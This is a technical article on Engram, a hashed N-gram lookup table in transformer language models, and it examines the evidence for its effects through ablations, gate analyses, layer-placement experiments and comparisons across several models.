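Even when researchers choose what a model memorises, they still have to find where the network stores it. An alternative is to build a lookup table into the model, where researchers can see which entries it reads for a given text. Cheng and colleagues, at Peking University and the AI company DeepSeek, did this with Engram, a component that retrieves stored vectors for sequences of two or three tokens.

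The Engram paper argues that ordinary transformers waste early layers on rebuilding a table of token sequences. If so, giving the model that table explicitly should improve its recall and free those layers for reasoning.

### How Engram looks up a phrase

Suppose a text contains "Princess of Wales" and each word is one token. When the model reaches "Wales", Engram does the following:

1. It maps each token to a standard form, so that "Princess" and "princess" count as the same token. This shrinks a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens by 23%.
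2. It takes the N-grams of two and three tokens that end at "Wales", which are "of wales" and "princess of wales".
3. It converts each N-gram into row numbers with eight hash functions, which are fixed formulas that scatter N-grams over the rows of a table. Each function has its own table, so the two N-grams select 16 rows.
4. It joins the 16 rows into one vector, $e$.
5. It multiplies a transformed version of $e$ by a number between 0 and 1, called the gate, and adds the result to the hidden state.

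Hashing is necessary because there are almost 10 billion possible pairs of standardised tokens, while each table in the main model, Engram-27B, has about 2.3 million rows. More than 4,000 possible pairs share each row, though most of them never occur in real text. The eight hash functions assign N-grams to rows differently, so two phrases that share a row in one table almost always have different rows in the others.

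The choice of rows is pure lookup, since it depends on only two or three tokens. This limits what the table can do. The longest N-gram ending at "Wales" doesn't include "Diana", so "Diana, Princess of Wales" and "Catherine, Princess of Wales" select the same 16 rows there. Those rows can represent the title but not which princess holds it, so the table can't fully resolve "Diana, Princess of Wales", the name Cheng and colleagues use to motivate it.

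A later step mixes in vectors that Engram retrieved at some earlier positions, including the comma after "Diana", where the vector could contain some information about the first name. However, removing this step made little difference to how well the model predicted text.

### Computing the gate

Engram retrieves the same rows for "Princess of Wales" in every text, even where they are misleading. The gate lets the model reduce their effect when they don't fit. Two learned matrices turn $e$ into a key, $k = W_K e$, and a value, $v = W_V e$. The gate compares the key with the current hidden state $h$:

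$$\alpha = \sigma\left(\frac{\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h)^\top\, \mathrm{RMSNorm}(k)}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

The model then adds $\alpha v$ to the hidden state. Here $d$ is the number of entries in $h$, which is 2,560 in Engram-27B, and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. RMSNorm rescales a vector and multiplies its entries by learned gains. If all the gains are 1, each rescaled vector has length $\sqrt{d}$, and the fraction equals $\sqrt{d}$ times the cosine similarity of $h$ and $k$.

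Since $\sqrt{2560}$ is about 50.6, a cosine of 0.05 gives a gate value of $\sigma(2.53)$, or about 0.93, and a cosine of −0.05 gives about 0.07. A small change in direction can therefore open or close the gate. Two random vectors of this width typically have a cosine within 0.02 of zero, which gives a gate value between roughly 0.27 and 0.73. About half of an unrelated entry would therefore pass through the gate unless the model had learned to block it.

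The gate controls how much of the retrieved vector enters the hidden state, but it can't change the vector's direction. The surrounding text can therefore strengthen or weaken the contribution of the princess's title, but the rest of the model has to identify her as Diana.

In Cheng and colleagues' examples, the gate opened most at the end of fixed phrases such as "Alexander the Great", "By the way" and "Princess of Wales". Engram-27B has tables at two layers and keeps four parallel versions of the hidden state, so each token has eight gates. The examples are somewhat selective because they show the gates that best matched such patterns.

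### A comparison at equal size

Engram-27B is a mixture-of-experts model. Its feed-forward layers consist of many small networks, called experts, and the model selects a few of them for each token. The baseline, MoE-27B, has 72 selectable experts in each layer. Engram-27B has 55 and uses the freed 5.7 billion parameters for its tables. Both models have 26.7 billion parameters in total, use 3.8 billion per token, and were trained on the same 262 billion tokens in the same order.

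| Test | MoE-27B | Engram-27B |
|---|---|---|
| PopQA (facts about entities) | 19.2 | 19.4 |
| TriviaQA (general trivia) | 48.8 | 50.7 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 57.4 | 60.4 |
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 50.9 | 55.9 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 58.4 | 60.6 |
| CCPM (matching classical Chinese poems) | 79.6 | 87.1 |

BBH rose by five points while PopQA barely changed, although one might expect a table of phrases to help most with facts. Cheng and colleagues take this as a sign that the table benefits reasoning. But the two models have equal storage, so there was no strong reason to expect Engram-27B to hold many more facts. Better text prediction also tends to raise scores on many tests at once, and with one training run per model, some of the differences may be chance.

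The table can't replace the experts. In smaller models of fixed size, prediction error was lowest when the table received about 20% to 25% of the parameters that are idle on any given token. With a larger share, losing experts increased the error more than the bigger table reduced it.

Long texts provide better evidence that the table helps with more than stored phrases. Cheng and colleagues took MoE-27B and an earlier checkpoint of Engram-27B that predicted ordinary text equally well, then trained both further on long texts. On a task that requires following a chain of variable assignments, Engram-27B scored 87.2 and MoE-27B scored 77.0. No table of common phrases could contain the assignments in a new text. Cheng and colleagues suggest that attention has more capacity for distant tokens when it no longer has to join nearby ones, but they infer this from the scores and don't examine what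 the attention heads did.

Alibaba's Qwen team found much less benefit in a similar equal-size comparison, reported in *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026). Moving a quarter of the parameters into an N-gram table lowered the prediction error slightly, from 1.202 to 1.197, but MMLU scores fell from 68.25 to 67.71 and BBH scores from 65.71 to 65.54.

Training length may explain part of the conflict. The Qwen models were trained on 300 tokens per active parameter, compared with about 69 for Engram-27B, so the Qwen version without a table had more opportunity to learn common phrases in its ordinary weights. In *Lngram*, Zheng, Xia and colleagues (2026) found that a related design lost much of its advantage with longer training. On the four tests used in both of their experiments, the average gain fell from 1.45 points after 35 billion training tokens to 0.46 after 140 billion.

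### Removing the table after training

Cheng and colleagues also set the table's output to zero in the trained Engram-27B. The model kept 29% to 44% of its original performance on factual tests, with TriviaQA the lowest, and 81% to 93% on reading comprehension, where the text supplies the answer. This difference makes it unlikely that removing the table's output simply damaged the model's use of language.

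At 29% of its original score, the model would get about 15 on TriviaQA, while MoE-27B, which never had a table, gets 48.8. The table therefore seems to have changed where the model stores facts much more than how many it stores. Training puts facts in the table that it would otherwise put in the experts or attention layers.

The size of the drop does not measure how much the ordinary layers could do alone, because they were trained with the table and removing it gave later layers unfamiliar inputs. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this, so they emphasise the two kinds of test at the extremes. The experiment also can't show whether the table helps reasoning. A lower score on a reasoning test could come from missing facts, from unfamiliar inputs or from losing a real head start that the table had given the model.

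### Do hidden states mature earlier?

The main evidence that Engram frees early layers comes from two comparisons of hidden states. In one, Cheng and colleagues used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to an earlier layer. They measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between each layer's prediction and the model's final prediction, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and increases the more they differ. The divergence was lower in the Engram models than in MoE-27B, especially in the early layers.

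A simple N-gram table could produce this result without affecting reasoning. After "Alexander the", the next word is likely to be "Great", and the table can write that prediction directly into the hidden state. Early agreement with the final output then shows that some words are easy to predict from the previous two or three words. In a question about Dallas, an early "Austin" could equally come from a shortcut that doesn't identify Texas first.

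The other comparison used *centred kernel alignment*, or CKA, which measures whether two layers organise the same inputs in a similar way. Let each row of $X$ be the hidden state that one layer produces for a name, and let $Y$ hold the states for the same names from a layer of the other model. The matrices $K = XX^\top$ and $L = YY^\top$ list how similar each pair of names is within each layer. Then

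$$\mathrm{CKA}(K,L) = \frac{\mathrm{HSIC}(K,L)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{HSIC}(K,K)\;\mathrm{HSIC}(L,L)}}$$

HSIC, the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, measures how closely the two lists of similarities vary together. CKA is 1 when one set of vectors is a rotated and rescaled copy of the other, and close to 0 when the two are unrelated. If both layers place Michael Jordan near Tim Duncan and far from Paris, their CKA is high even if the vectors themselves look different.

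For each Engram layer $j$, Cheng and colleagues found the five most similar layers of MoE-27B and averaged their layer numbers, weighting each layer $i$ by its similarity $S_{ij}$:

$$a_j = \frac{\sum_i S_{ij}\, i}{\sum_i S_{ij}}$$

If layers 10 to 14 were all equally similar, the result would be 12. The result for layer 5 of Engram-27B was about 12. The method exaggerates the shift in the first two layers, because the average of five different layer numbers can't be below 3, but this doesn't affect layer 5.

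Cheng and colleagues conclude that Engram is functionally equivalent to a deeper model, but they compared hidden states only at the last token of a named entity. The table adds its vector for the end of the name at that token, so an early change is most likely to appear there. The same comparison at the end of a maths problem might show no change. High similarity between two layers also doesn't require either to have identified the names, since layers that only separate people from places would agree to some extent.

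Even so, recognising names earlier could help with multi-step questions. If a model represents Texas at layer 5 instead of layer 12, it has more layers left in which to look up the capital. If this is right, there should be fewer of the failures that other researchers corrected by back-patching, in which the model computed the intermediate result too late to use it. Swapping Texas for California should also take effect at an earlier layer in Engram-27B than in MoE-27B. Neither the logit lens nor CKA tests these predictions.

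### Moving the table and removing a layer

If the table helps mainly by giving later layers a head start, it should work best near the input. Cheng and colleagues tried every position in a 12-layer model whose prediction error without a table was 1.808. The best single position was layer 2, which lowered the error to 1.770. Layer 1 was slightly worse, perhaps because attention has not yet run there, so the hidden state that controls the gate contains nothing about the surrounding text. By layer 2, one round of attention has added some of that information. Beyond layer 2, the benefit shrank as the table moved deeper. Splitting the same number of parameters between layers 2 and 6 lowered the error slightly further, to 1.768.

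The Qwen team found no such pattern:

| Position of the table | Prediction error | Average over nine tests |
|---|---|---|
| No table | 1.585 | 45.44 |
| Layer 1 | 1.541 | 47.30 |
| Layer 2 | 1.541 | 47.94 |
| Layer 4 | 1.544 | 46.89 |
| Layer 10 | 1.544 | 46.62 |
| Layer 15 | 1.543 | 47.37 |
| Layer 25 | 1.541 | 47.40 |

The model without a table had fewer parameters, so the fair comparison is between tables at different layers. A table at layer 25 lowered the prediction error as much as one at layer 2 and kept most of the gain on the tests, although its vectors arrive too late for the first 24 layers to use. This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the benefit comes mainly from joining the tokens of names sooner, though early layers might still leave some work for a later table to do. The Qwen team chose layer 2 because the computer can fetch the rows from slower memory while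 layer 1 runs.

Zheng and colleagues tested the claim about depth more directly by removing a layer. Their design, Lngram, takes its keys from hidden states instead of tokens. It multiplies the hidden state by a learned matrix, records only whether each resulting number is positive, and groups these yes-or-no values in fours. Each group forms one of 16 symbols, and the symbols at two or three successive positions select a row of the table.

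Deriving keys from hidden states allows Lngram to work with images, which have no words to serve as keys, but it makes lookup harder to distinguish from computation. A hidden state can already contain information from anywhere in the preceding text, so the key may be an intermediate result of computation.

A 24-layer model without Lngram averaged 51.5% over five tests, and the same model with Lngram averaged 52.9%. With Lngram but only 23 layers, the model averaged 52.1%, still above the 24-layer baseline, though it did worse on two tests, PIQA and MMLU. The MMLU difference is weak evidence because all the MMLU scores were close to the 25% expected from guessing.

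Zheng and colleagues conclude that the table can replace part of a layer's computation. In their experiment, adding the table helped more than removing one layer hurt, but that could be true of any improvement, including more training data. To test their conclusion, they would also need a 23-layer model without a table. If Lngram replaces part of a layer's computation, removing a layer should reduce performance less in the model with Lngram than in the model without it. Their CKA measurements suggest a modest effect, since layers in the model with Lngram resembled baseline layers only two or three steps deeper.

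### Retrieval or a useful extra pathway?

A table could also improve a model regardless of what its rows contain, because it adds parameters and a new path into the hidden state. Researchers can test this by holding the gate constant, giving the table keys from another text, or training a model whose table contains fixed random numbers.

In *Does Engram Do Memory Retrieval in Autoregressive Image Generation?*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) did all three with a model that generates images. The model represents an image as 256 tokens on a 16-by-16 grid and produces them in order, so a version of Engram can use short sequences of image tokens as keys. They judged image quality by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which measures how much generated images differ statistically from real ones, so lower is better.

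At equal total size, every version with a table did worse than the plain model, which scored 2.02. The tests therefore examined how the model used a table that had not improved its images. With the gate fixed at various values, one trained model scored as follows:

| Gate | FID, from 10,000 images |
|---|---|
| 0 (table switched off) | 115.09 |
| 0.10 | 4.49 |
| 0.25 | 4.52 |
| Learned | 4.89 |
| 0.50 | 4.92 |
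| 1 | 6.53 |

A small constant gate did slightly better than the learned one, so learning when to use the table did not help this model. The collapse with the gate set to zero is less informative, because the model had never trained without the table. The ablation of Engram-27B has the same limitation.

To test the keys, Wang and colleagues fed tokens from another image to the table, kept the original image tokens for the rest of the model, and measured how much the next-token prediction changed. The model's original first choice fell to between fourth and fifth place on average, whether the other image showed the same class of object or a different one. It fell to sixth with keys from a random image, and to about 293rd when every key pointed to a single row.

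Swapping the keys did change the prediction, which counts against Wang and colleagues' conclusion that the keys don't select content. With the correct keys, the original first choice would by definition have stayed in first place. After the swap, only 61% to 63% of the top five tokens remained the same. Matching the class of object is also the wrong standard for a table that responds to two or three neighbouring tokens. Two pictures of goldfish can differ at any given spot, so a genuine lookup table would retrieve the wrong row whether the keys came from another goldfish picture or a picture of a volcano.

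The strongest result is that the table's learned contents mattered very little. Wang and colleagues trained a model from scratch with a table of random numbers that stayed fixed throughout. Its FID (lower is better) was 2.53, compared with 2.43 for a model with a learned table, and it did better on another measure of image quality.

A random table can still be useful for retrieval, because it gives each short sequence its own distinctive vector. The network can use these vectors as labels and learn in its ordinary layers what each label means. This resembles the hash-and-lookup hypothesis from Google DeepMind's study of athletes, in which early layers give each name a distinctive code and later layers look it up. To test whether the labels matter, the experimenters would also have to scramble the keys from the start of training, so that the same sequence no longer always retrieved the same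 vector.

These results don't transfer easily to language. The image model had only about 177 million parameters, excluding the table, and its table had not improved quality. Image tokens also have no equivalent of a proper name, whose meaning a model can't work out from its parts. Cheng and colleagues found that removing the context-dependent gate from a language model and retraining it caused one of the largest increases in prediction error among the changes they tried, so a constant gate is probably not good enough for language models.

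### A table that training switched off

The clearest failure in a language model is in Metis-1.6, a pair of models built by a single researcher. In *Think Twice*, Vollmer (2026) gave the larger model a table of 1.77 billion parameters based on Engram. The table's gates almost closed during training, and their average values were between 0.0001 and 0.0031 by the end of pretraining. Deleting the table from the released model reduced its prediction error on a sample of text by less than 0.001.

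This removal is easy to interpret, unlike the ablation of Engram-27B. The rest of the model had effectively learned to work without the table, so removing it did not create unfamiliar conditions. The result also shows that a model can have a lookup table without using it.

Vollmer suggests two causes. The first layers of Metis contain short convolutions, which combine each token with the three before it and might make the table redundant. Different N-grams also share rows, which adds noise. Neither explanation is fully convincing by itself. The Qwen models in the placement experiment also have short convolutions, yet they benefited from a table. The Metis tables had about 1.7 million rows each, not far below the 2.3 million in Engram-27B, although Metis trained on about three times as much text.

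The gate is a more likely culprit, because Metis used a different formula:

$$g = \sigma\left(\frac{h^\top u}{\sqrt{d}} + b\right)$$

The vector $u$ and the number $b$ are learned, and both are the same for every phrase. The retrieved vector doesn't appear in the formula, so the gate can't depend on whether a particular entry fits the context. If many entries are noisy, the simplest way to reduce the damage is to lower $b$, which blocks every entry. Engram's gate has no single number that does this, and it can block one entry while letting another through.

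Training was also faulty, because the optimiser Vollmer chose never ran and a naming error meant the attention layers trained with a different method from the one intended. Metis's failure is therefore good evidence that one version of the idea can fail, but weak evidence about Engram's design.

### Tables in released models

Two released language models contain N-gram tables. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has them at layers 2 and 15 and uses sequences of up to four tokens. Their 768 million rows take up 40% of the model's file. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next has one set of tables at layer 2, with 320 million rows and sequences of up to three tokens.

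In *Let the Gate Decide*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) set every row to zero in both models. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points.

| Test | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next |
|---|---|---|
| PopQA | −36.8 | −12.9 |
| TriviaQA | −14.4 | −9.7 |
| NQ-open (factual questions) | −9.3 | −5.2 |
| CMMLU (Chinese exam questions) | −8.1 | −4.5 |

DeepSeek's PopQA accuracy fell from 52.4% to about 16%. Its answers remained well formed, but the facts were wrong. As with Engram-27B, the rest of each model was trained with the table, so these figures measure how much the finished models depend on it, not how many facts it added. The result for Qwen also shows that a table can matter in a model with early convolutions, which is further evidence against redundancy as the explanation for Metis.

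Chen and colleagues also measured the gates across thousands of questions, which is stronger evidence than a few chosen phrases. The gates were generally larger for rare N-grams, which often belong to names, than for common ones. For "Who is the author of The Pianoplayers?", one of DeepSeek's gates was 0.035 at "The" and between 0.20 and 0.26 at the three tokens of "Pianoplayers".

The gates also varied with context. For the phrase "a good", their combined strength was more than 50 times as high in "key to a good holiday" as in "there is a good and clear reason". Before applying the sigmoid, both released models take the square root of the input's magnitude and keep its sign, which makes extreme gate values less common. With this change, the cosines of 0.05 and −0.05 in the earlier example would give gates of about 0.83 and 0.17.

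In an experiment that comes closer to testing the contents, Chen and colleagues compressed DeepSeek's rows to roughly one bit per number, which keeps only a coarse version of each vector. PopQA accuracy fell by 3.9 points overall, by 6.2 points for the quarter of questions about the least popular subjects, and by 1.5 points for the most popular. Accuracy did not fall when they used the coarse rows to compute only the gates, but nearly the whole loss remained when they used them only for the values. DeepSeek therefore depends on the detailed contents of the vectors it adds, particularly for obscure subjects.

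This still doesn't show that the rows contain the facts. The image model also failed badly when Wang and colleagues replaced its finished table with random numbers, yet a model trained with random numbers from the start did almost as well as one with a learned table. DeepSeek's rows for "Pianoplayers" might contain something about the author, Anthony Burgess, or they might just identify the novel so that later layers can retrieve the author from their own weights. Even in the second case, coarser rows would cause the same errors, because they would make the novel harder to identify.

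Swapping the rows for those of another novel wouldn't distinguish these possibilities, because the answer should change to the other author in both cases. Training a language model with a fixed random table would be more revealing, because the table's rows could distinguish phrases but could not contain facts. If such a model answered questions about obscure subjects as well as one with a learned table, Engram's main contribution would be to join the tokens of a name in one step, and the ordinary layers would still recall the facts about it.
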